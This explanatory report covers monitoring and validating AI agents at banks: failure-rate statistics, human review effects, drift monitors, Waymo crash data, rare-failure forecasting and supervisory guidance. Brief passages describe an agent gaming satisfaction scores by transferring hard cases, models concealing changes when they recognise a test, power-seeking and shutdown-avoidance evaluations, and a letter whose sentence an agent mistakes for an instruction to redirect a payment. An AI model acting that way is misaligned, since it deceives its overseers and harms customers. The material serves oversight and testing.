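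Tests that are valid at any time avoid this. The bank starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 2 after each failure, because a failure is twice as likely at a 2% rate as at 1%, and by 0.98/0.99 after each success. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however often the bank looks. Statisticians call a score of this kind an e-process, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reviews the theory. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes how a firm could use one to check a deployed classifier after each prediction, at the end of each shift or after some outside event, without raising the false-alarm rate.

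If the agent fails in 2% of cases from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 770 cases on average. But if the agent works well for 10,000 cases and then gets worse, the score falls so low in the meantime that it needs about 8,700 more cases to reach 20. The test is therefore suited to checking whether a new agent meets its target. The CUSUM chart is better for detecting a later decline, because it tracks the logarithm of the same score and resets it to 0 whenever it becomes negative.

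Loan models are also harder to monitor because a recession raises defaults on good and bad loans alike. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether a model still ranks loans correctly by risk, while allowing the overall default rate to vary from month to month. At the 5% level, its false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average. Separate monthly tests at 5% would achieve the same average, but each would use only one month of data, whereas this method accumulates evidence across months.

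A bank can check whether outside events are affecting an agent's results by sending a small random share of cases to staff instead. If an outage at a card supplier doubles the failure rate for both the agent and staff, the agent is probably not the cause of the increase. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists such hold-out groups among the remedies for systems that influence their own results.

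### When reviewers change the result

Human review protects customers, but it also alters the results that the bank uses to judge the agent. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers correct 40, and the other 10 cause losses. If the bank counts only the losses, it will put the agent's error rate at 1% when it is really 5%. If it then stops the review as unnecessary, the number of losses will rise fivefold.

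Losses may not rise even when the agent gets worse. If it makes 100 errors in the next 1,000 payments, but reviewers have become more alert and correct 90 of them, the bank still has 10 losses.

Feng and colleagues studied the same effect in a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Doctors give patients with high predicted risk a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission. For example, 40 of 100 high-risk patients might return without follow-up. If follow-up prevents half of these readmissions, only 20 return. The model therefore appears less accurate when its predictions help doctors prevent more readmissions. Feng and colleagues consider correcting for this with causal methods or collecting data from patients whom the hospital randomly assigns to follow-up.

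For an agent, the simplest remedy is to record each proposed action before anyone reviews it, and count errors in the proposals. Override counts partly measure these errors, and would have risen from 40 to 90 in the example, but they also depend on the reviewers. A tired reviewer who approves everything reduces the override rate to zero. The bank can check for this by giving a random sample of proposals to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision. It could also let a random share of small refunds through without review and observe what happens, but this would be too risky for large payments.

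Human involvement is common enough to affect most published results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed practitioners working on 86 deployed systems, found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes and that 74% of teams rely mainly on human evaluation. Results from such systems reflect the work of both the agent and the people supervising it.

### Monitoring behaviour instead

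Because results arrive late, many proposals would have banks monitor a system's inputs or behavior, which they can see immediately. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated changes. The monitors caught every change that affected the transactions' characteristics but missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent.

An agent can have the same problem. If the bank's refund policy changes and nobody updates the agent, it will go on treating customers as before. Its behaviour will look stable while more and more of its decisions are wrong.

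Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose a way to measure changes in a language model's behaviour. The tester gives the model the same prompt many times, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the share of each. Repeating this later gives a second set of shares to compare with the first. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If an agent used to refund a fee in 90% of runs and pass it to staff in 10%, and now does so in 70% and 30%, the distance is

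½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

Garcia-Lorite and Merino stress that the distance doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. The framework can measure correctness or expected losses if the tester specifies which answers are wrong and how much loss each one causes, but then it needs a ground truth, as any other test does.

One of their two examples has a known correct answer. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a borrower's income and debts with rules that made the borrower a medium risk, and it sometimes answered "high". With one prompt, it corrected itself later in the same answer. Some answers to that prompt were wrong if judged by their first classification, but all were right if read to the end. How answers are grouped can therefore change the measured behaviour even when the model's text is identical.

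In the other example, the model recommended a music album, usually 50 times per prompt. Garcia-Lorite and Merino treated differences of more than 6 percentage points as a change, a threshold they call a descriptive tolerance. If an answer's true share is 90%, two samples of 50 will differ by chance by more than 6 points about a quarter of the time. A bank that used this threshold for alarms would get far too many false alarms. They report no production data, so the framework's value for monitoring live agents is still untested.

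*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the sampling problem better. When its method detects no change, it calculates how large a change it could have missed. The paper also found that letting a model reason before answering hid most of the effect of harmful training, so a bank should test its agent with the settings it uses with customers. The method cannot detect a change that a model conceals because it recognises the test.

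A monitor that intervenes during a run should at least do better than intervening at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stops an agent after repeated tool errors, or if its answer contains a number found in none of its sources. With GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. But the monitor stopped the agent on 33.5% of tasks, and stopping it on the same share of tasks at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37.1%. Only about 4 points of the 23-point drop therefore came from telling good answers from bad ones.

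### Belief at Risk

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, tries to combine uncertainty and losses in one score. The name suggests a measure of the agent's own state, but the method infers the state of the market in which a trading agent acts. Each day a language model gives probabilities for four states: risk-on (investors are willing to take risks), neutral, risk-off and crisis. A Bayesian filter combines these probabilities with the previous day's belief, on the assumption that the market usually stays in the same state. The result is a smoother belief, from which Dixon calculates

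Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + drift) × tail loss

Uncertainty is 0 when the filter assigns a probability of 1 to one state and 1 when it assigns equal probability to all four. Drift measures how much these probabilities have changed since the previous day. The tail loss is the average loss on the worst 5% of the last 60 trading days, which is only three days.

Because the formula multiplies these terms, it gives a low score to a confident but mistaken agent, which Dixon warns can be very risky. Suppose the tail loss is 3% and the belief hasn't changed since yesterday. If the filter gives the four states probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, uncertainty is 0.92 and the score is 0.028. If it gives neutral 97% and each of the others 1%, uncertainty is 0.12 and the score is 0.0036. The second score is almost eight times lower, even if the market is actually in crisis.

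Dixon tested the method on share prices from 2021 to 2025. The score was highest between March and June 2025, during the turmoil over US tariffs and the conflict between Israel and Iran. That timing is plausible, but Dixon did not check for look-ahead bias. Dixon judged the filter's beliefs against labels that came from rules of thumb about market movements. The method builds on *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which acknowledges that nobody observes the true state directly and that the filter itself needs validation.

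Unlike the behavioural monitors, Belief-at-Risk partly measures results, because it includes tail loss. To use it for a customer-service agent, however, a bank would have to define the hidden states and supply the losses, and the loss data would still arrive late and incomplete.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) comes closer to inferring an agent's own state by using signals from inside the model to predict whether the next action will be risky. The same signal can mean different things in different settings, so the monitor needs calibration for each one. It also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

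### What banks have published

Published accounts of agents at banks vary in how much they reveal about live results. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent deployed at NatWest that directs reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments to the right team. The agent classified simulated cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's older telephone menu. But all of the paper's results come from simulated customers, expert testers and attack prompts, so they don't show how many real customers reached the right team.

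*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports live results from five agents at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. The bank releases each new version to 1–5% of customers and monitors satisfaction, errors, transfers to staff and the self-service rate (the share of requests resolved without staff). It measures satisfaction by asking customers right after the conversation whether they would recommend the service. The table shows the percentage-point changes measured in randomised comparisons.

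| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

The gains for card delivery are large partly because the earlier agent could only look up information and transfer customers to staff. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the cases that the agents pass on to staff are probably harder.

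Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases. If 30% of problems are hard, and the agent satisfies 80% of customers with easy problems and 40% of those with hard ones, its average score is 68%. If it transfers every hard case, its score rises to 80%, even though it handles no case better than before. The bank therefore also needs to monitor the self-service rate.

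They also found that versions with fewer failures in offline tests had more satisfied customers. However, they had used the same tests to reject unpromising versions, so they never learned whether customers would have liked the rejected versions.

Customer satisfaction is a real result, but it is measured early. A customer who asks about a missing card rates the conversation before the replacement arrives. Gupta and colleagues give no figures for complaints, reversals or losses, which would show whether the agent's promises were kept.

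Commonwealth Bank of Australia had trouble with a different measure, call volume. In 2025 it announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs, then reversed the decision and admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). According to People Matters, the bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, while the union said calls were rising, the bank was asking staff to work overtime and team leaders were answering calls.

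## How many cases it takes to rule out rare failures

A bank that reviews 50 cases a day can detect a rise in its agent's failure rate from 1% to 2% within weeks. But some failures, such as paying a customer's savings to a stranger, would be unacceptable even at a rate of 1 in 10,000. To show that an agent avoids such a failure, people usually point to a long series of runs in which it never happened, but this proves less than they tend to expect.

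### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of cases and its runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if the bank sees no failures in 300 runs, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it needs 30,000 runs without a failure. For 99% confidence it would need 46,000, and for 50% only 6,900. Kalra and Paddock write in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components.

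An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the bank requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. A failure raises the bound, as the next table shows.

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Bound after 30,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,000 |
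| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 3.5 in 10,000 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 5.7 in 10,000 | 170,000 |

One failure raises the bound by more than half. The bank should decide before the test how many failures it will allow, because extending the test after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass. If the bank plans 30,000 runs and extends the test to 47,000 only if it sees one failure, an agent that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 cases will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

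Someone also has to check every run. At 50 reviews a day, checking 30,000 cases would take 600 working days. The bank could rely on complaints, reversals and similar signals instead, but in the earlier example these caught only 55% of failures. If they detected no failures in 30,000 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ (0.55 × 30,000), or about 1.8 in 10,000.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

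A bank could quickly reach 30,000 runs by writing 100 test tasks and running each 300 times. But many faults depend on the task. If the agent mishandles every joint account and none of the 100 tasks includes one, more repetitions will not reveal the problem. For faults like this, the bank has 100 observations and a bound of about 3%, even if it chose the tasks at random from its real cases.

Repeating the same tasks can make a pass rate much less certain than the number of attempts suggests. In the Bank-World tests of simulated banking work, GPT-6.1 Sol fully passed 110 of 200 single-turn attempts, or 55%, but these were eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. If all 200 attempts had been independent, the 95% interval would run from 48% to 62%. Rupawalla reports a wider interval of 39.5% to 70.0%, calculated by randomly drawing 25 tasks with replacement from the original set 20,000 times and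 keeping each task's eight attempts together.

The reported interval is 30.5 percentage points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 7.8 points. The effective sample size is therefore

0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.078² = 41

The 200 attempts have a design effect of 4.9, so their effective sample size is about 41. With eight attempts per task, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between two attempts at the same task. At that correlation, running each task 1,000 times would raise the effective sample size only from 41 to about 45. Adding another 25 tasks, with eight attempts each, would instead double it to about 82.

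Live cases are more varied than test tasks, but they can also share a cause of failure. An agent that miscalculates interest at the end of the tax year may handle 30,000 cases correctly in the months before. A faulty update to a shared tool can cause hundreds of errors in an afternoon.

### Passing once and passing every time

An agent with a 55% pass rate might pass about half the tasks every time, or pass every task about half the time. To tell these apart, testers use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent passed a task in c of eight attempts, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only passes:

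(number of ways to choose k of the c passes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the 8 attempts)

For a task with six passes, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. The tester then averages these values over tasks. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. The next table gives both for the single-turn tasks.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once in eight attempts | Tasks passed in all eight attempts |
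|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 68% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 76% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 80% | 4% |

Opus and Gemini have similar averages, but Opus passed six of the 25 tasks every time, while Gemini failed every task at least once. A bank deciding which tasks to hand over without supervision would learn more from the last column than the first.

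Sol passed eight tasks on every attempt and five on none. If its chance of passing had been 55% on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts at a given task only 0.8% of the time (0.55⁸). Raising an agent's average pass rate to a power is therefore the wrong way to estimate its consistency.

Eight passes out of eight are still weak evidence that an agent can do a given task reliably. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate. Rupawalla notes that pass^k predicts the results of new attempts only if the attempts at each task are independent and the agent's configuration stays fixed.

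Models are also inconsistent on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

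Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Each of the five models could answer every family correctly at least once in four tries, so they did not lack the ability. However, Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Error rates would probably be lower on ordinary text questions.

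A bank can use variants in the same way, for example by wording one refund request in four ways. This tests whether the agent's success depends on the wording, which repeating one version can't show.

### When the agent changes

The rule of three assumes that every run had the same chance of failure. Changing the model, the prompt or a tool may change that chance, so the count of clean runs starts again at zero. A bank that reviews 1,000 cases a month and updates its agent every month can never show that the agent's failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 using only the current version's results.

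To count the old runs as well, the bank has to assume a limit on how much worse the new agent could be. Call this limit c, so that the new failure rate is at most c times the old one. If both versions have clean records, the bound on the new agent's failure rate is

3 ÷ (new runs + old runs ÷ c)

Each old run counts as 1/c of a new one. The table shows the effect for 30,000 old runs and 3,000 new ones.

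| Assumption about the new agent | Upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|
| No worse than the old one (c = 1) | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| At most twice as bad | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| At most five times as bad | 3.3 in 10,000 |
| At most ten times as bad | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| No assumption, so old runs don't count | 10 in 10,000 |

The bank can't estimate c from these runs, because two clean records contain no failures to compare. It might argue for a small c if both versions make minor errors at similar rates, but minor and serious errors may have different causes. A new tool can also make new failures possible. If the old agent couldn't send money abroad, its clean record is no evidence about foreign payments, and the bank couldn't defend any value of c. The easiest change to defend is one that leaves everything the model receives unchanged, such as moving a database to a faster server.

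Assuming that nothing changed can still be useful. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, recommends checking whether a claim would hold under "invariance of everything" because this reveals overoptimistic claims. In the example, the bank would not have enough evidence to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, even if all 33,000 runs counted in full.

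The same contributor prefers to ask how much running without errors adds to the confidence that developers already had. Suppose that after reviewing an agent's design, a bank is 90% sure that the agent never makes a certain error and sees a 10% chance that it makes the error once in 1,000 cases. After 3,000 runs without the error, that chance falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000, the same runs lower the chance only to 7.6%. The initial 90% confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a limit in the payment software that the agent cannot override.

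### When a few large losses dominate

A count of failures gives a wrong $5 fee the same weight as a wrong $5 million payment. Averaging the losses doesn't solve this problem if the large ones are rare. For example, an agent might make a $50 mistake in 2% of cases, which costs the bank an average of $1 per case. If it also makes a $5 million mistake in 1 case in 50,000, that adds $100 per case.

In a test of 10,000 cases, there is an 82% chance that the large mistake never occurs, and the bank will then estimate the average loss at about $1 per case. If the mistake occurs once, the estimate will be about $501. No possible estimate is close to the true average of $101.

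The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses with a heavy tail. In it, the share of losses larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With an α of 1.1, losses above $2 million are almost half as common as losses above $1 million, and the same ratio holds each time the threshold doubles.

| α | Share of the total that comes from the largest 1% of losses | Increase in data needed to halve the typical error of the average |
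|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 66% | about 2,000 times |

Banks have already tried to model losses of this kind. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, so it would include an agent's mistaken payments. In 2006 the Basel Committee introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach, which let banks use their own models to calculate their capital for this risk, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The models had to estimate a yearly loss that the bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years. To confirm such an estimate from results alone, a bank would need about 3,000 years of records without a larger loss.

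In March 2016 the Committee proposed replacing these models with a formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses, and it published the final version in December 2017. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, the Committee wanted to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk, and it left national authorities some discretion over the use of loss data. The current rules, set out in BIS's *Definitions and application*, took effect in January 2023 and no longer allow internal models for this purpose.

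The Committee had other reasons besides the shortage of data, so its decision does not prove that modelling rare losses is useless. The trade press article *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks planned to keep using their models under Pillar 2, the part of the capital rules that covers risks specific to each bank. The precedent for agents is that a bank may use a model of rare losses to explore what could go wrong, even if supervisors won't accept the model's figure as the basis for minimum capital.

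### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that results can show whether an autonomous system is safe, but in 2016 that looked unlikely. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

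Google's project became the taxi company Waymo. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
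| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the count reaches only 8.8, far below 58. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of zero would barely be significant. Kalra and Paddock had expected this difference between injuries and deaths. They thought a few million miles might be enough to demonstrate safety for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

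Waymo has an interest in the result, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

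This works for the same reasons as a value-at-risk backtest. A crash is easy to recognise, it happens at once, and people care how severe it is. US rules require companies to report crashes, so the count doesn't depend on whether a victim complains. Waymo also publishes its mileage, which the rules don't require. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because it didn't have their mileage.

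Comparing the cars with human drivers still took considerable work because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS estimated that only 22% of the 736 driverless and supervised crashes it examined would normally have been reported to the police. Comparing the raw reports with police records would therefore have made the cars look more than four times as dangerous as they were. Waymo corrects the human injury crash rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

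A bank that compares an agent with its staff could make the same mistake. It may have a complete log of the agent's actions but learn of an employee's errors only when a customer complains. To compare them fairly, it would have to audit both the same way, on the same mix of cases.

Waymo's figures do not meet the condition that all cases come from one unchanged system. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. The totals show that its cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but a new release could be worse. To decide whether a release is safe enough, Waymo relies on a separate set of tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

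The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo notes that its cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Likewise, a customer-service agent's good record on card replacements would be poor evidence of how it handles mortgages.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

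Few banks will have the equivalent of 271 million miles. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method, developed largely at Anthropic, that is meant to forecast rare failures from a much smaller test. An ordinary test runs each query once and records only whether the model failed. This method instead estimates each query's probability of failure, which distinguishes a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that fails once in a billion, even if neither fails in a single run.

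The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities. Write Q(n) for the level that only 1 query in n exceeds. Under the method's assumption,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Between these two points, −log₁₀ Q falls from 4 to 3, so it is multiplied by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

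| Number of queries | −log Q(n) | Forecast of the highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A bank that saw no failures in 1,000 cases could use such a forecast to decide whether the agent is ready for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

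The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the probabilities, were too low in 72%. Underestimates matter most for safety because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which a developer can read directly from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a key term as a failure and sampled each query 100 or 500 times. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different standing instructions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but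 it rose to 14 when no instruction in the small test used to make the forecast had made the model favour the bad action.

Testing an agent this way would take more work, because the bank would have to repeat whole runs. Measuring failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 for each of 1,000 cases could take tens of millions of runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to have the highest failure probabilities.

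The forecasts also depend on an assumption about the tail. Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the probabilities, once transformed, follow one of these, the Gumbel pattern. It often fitted well, but they never tested a forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, where checking it directly would be too expensive.

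They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when customers change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Even if the source stays the same, a small test may contain no example of what causes the failure. If 1 letter in 50,000 contains a sentence that the agent mistakes for an instruction to change the recipient of a payment, a random test of 1,000 letters has a 98% chance of containing no such letter. The letters in that test might all have failure probabilities near zero, so the forecast for 100,000 letters would be near zero too, even though about two of them would contain the sentence.

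## What supervisors and validators ask for instead

US supervisors have not told banks which tests to run on a generative system or an agent. Their 2011 guidance on models made outcomes analysis one of three parts of validation. The April 2026 version kept outcomes analysis but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose their own evidence for these systems, and there is no agreement on whether to manage an agent as a model, an operational risk or something like an employee.

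### The gap in US guidance

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies make the exclusion in a footnote and leave the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management. The guidance is voluntary even for the models it covers. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

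Even without the footnote, the guidance would not cover much of what these systems do, because it defines a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates". A probability of default fits this definition, but a refund or a paragraph about rising rents does not. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition of a model among the main changes since 2011.

The guidance can also cover only part of a system. Suppose an agent decides whether to raise customers' credit limits and consults a conventional scoring model first. The guidance covers the scoring model, whose scores the bank can compare with later defaults, but not the agent. The bank could therefore validate the model thoroughly and never learn how often the agent ignored its scores.

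In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. That request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Examiners have already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) quotes Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve as saying that banks were relying on existing frameworks and that supervisors should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

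The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but created a risk by not replacing it. It expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests its agents and who independently challenges the results. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office judged the 2011 guidance to be a rule in practice, so a bank has some reason to treat an examiner's informal question as more than a suggestion.

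### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the term it now uses for AI following an executive order. The framework sets no requirements, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. It is still the best indication of what an OCC examiner may ask to see.

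Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Under the model guidance, by contrast, greater complexity raises a model's inherent risk.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the individual parts. Several describe evidence that a bank could produce:

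- **Purpose.** The bank may record what the agent is and isn't designed to do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it.
- **Model risk.** Some principles from the model guidance "may be instructive", but the bank can adapt how often and how independently it validates a system. Relevant factors include how often the system changes and whether it gives different answers to the same input.
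- **Monitoring.** This may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.
- **Testing.** The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how important the use is.
- **Resilience.** For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the agent and repair the damage. This part also covers outside agents that deal with the bank, such as one a customer sends to dispute a fee.

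The OCC groups testing with documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", which it describes as evidence that the controls on a system keep working. A value-at-risk (VaR) backtest checks whether the model's output was right, whereas evidence about controls shows whether the bank would stop or repair a wrong output. A bank can gather this evidence without knowing the right answer in every case.

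The framework leaves the amount of evidence to judgement. Suppose two banks report that they monitor rare failures and have seen none. One has checked 300 cases and the other 30,000, so by the rule of three their upper bounds on the failure rate are 1% and 0.01%. An examiner can't determine from the OCC's principle which of these is enough for an agent that can move $10,000.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

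### Rules in other countries

Canada and the UK have broader definitions of a model. Canada's financial supervisor issued guideline E-23 in 2025. It takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The UK's SS1/23, in force since May 2024 for banks that use internal models to set their capital, includes models with qualitative output. A system that drafts credit memos could therefore fall under either, but validators would still have no ground truth for the memos and would have to find a substitute.

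Article 72 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. High-risk uses include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but a memo about a restaurant chain's loan or an agent that refunds fees would normally fall outside that category. The monitoring also depends on what data is available, so a provider that relied on complaints would miss every failure that nobody reported.

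In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 draft practices for adopting AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), they cover firm-wide governance and the stages of developing and using a system. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards, including for agents. A notice from the Bank of Japan (2026) announced the final version in October. The draft practices are advice to firms about managing AI, and a firm could adopt them without deciding what result would make it withdraw an agent.

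### What goes into a validation file

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to generative AI. He prefers "evals", sets of tests designed for a particular use. He compares standard validation and evals to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick, though skill at one doesn't carry over to the other. He also lists practices already in use at leading institutions. For five of them, the table shows what results could count against a system and what a good result would leave unknown.

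| Practice | Result that would count against the system | What a good result leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Evals | More errors than the bank decided in advance to accept | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
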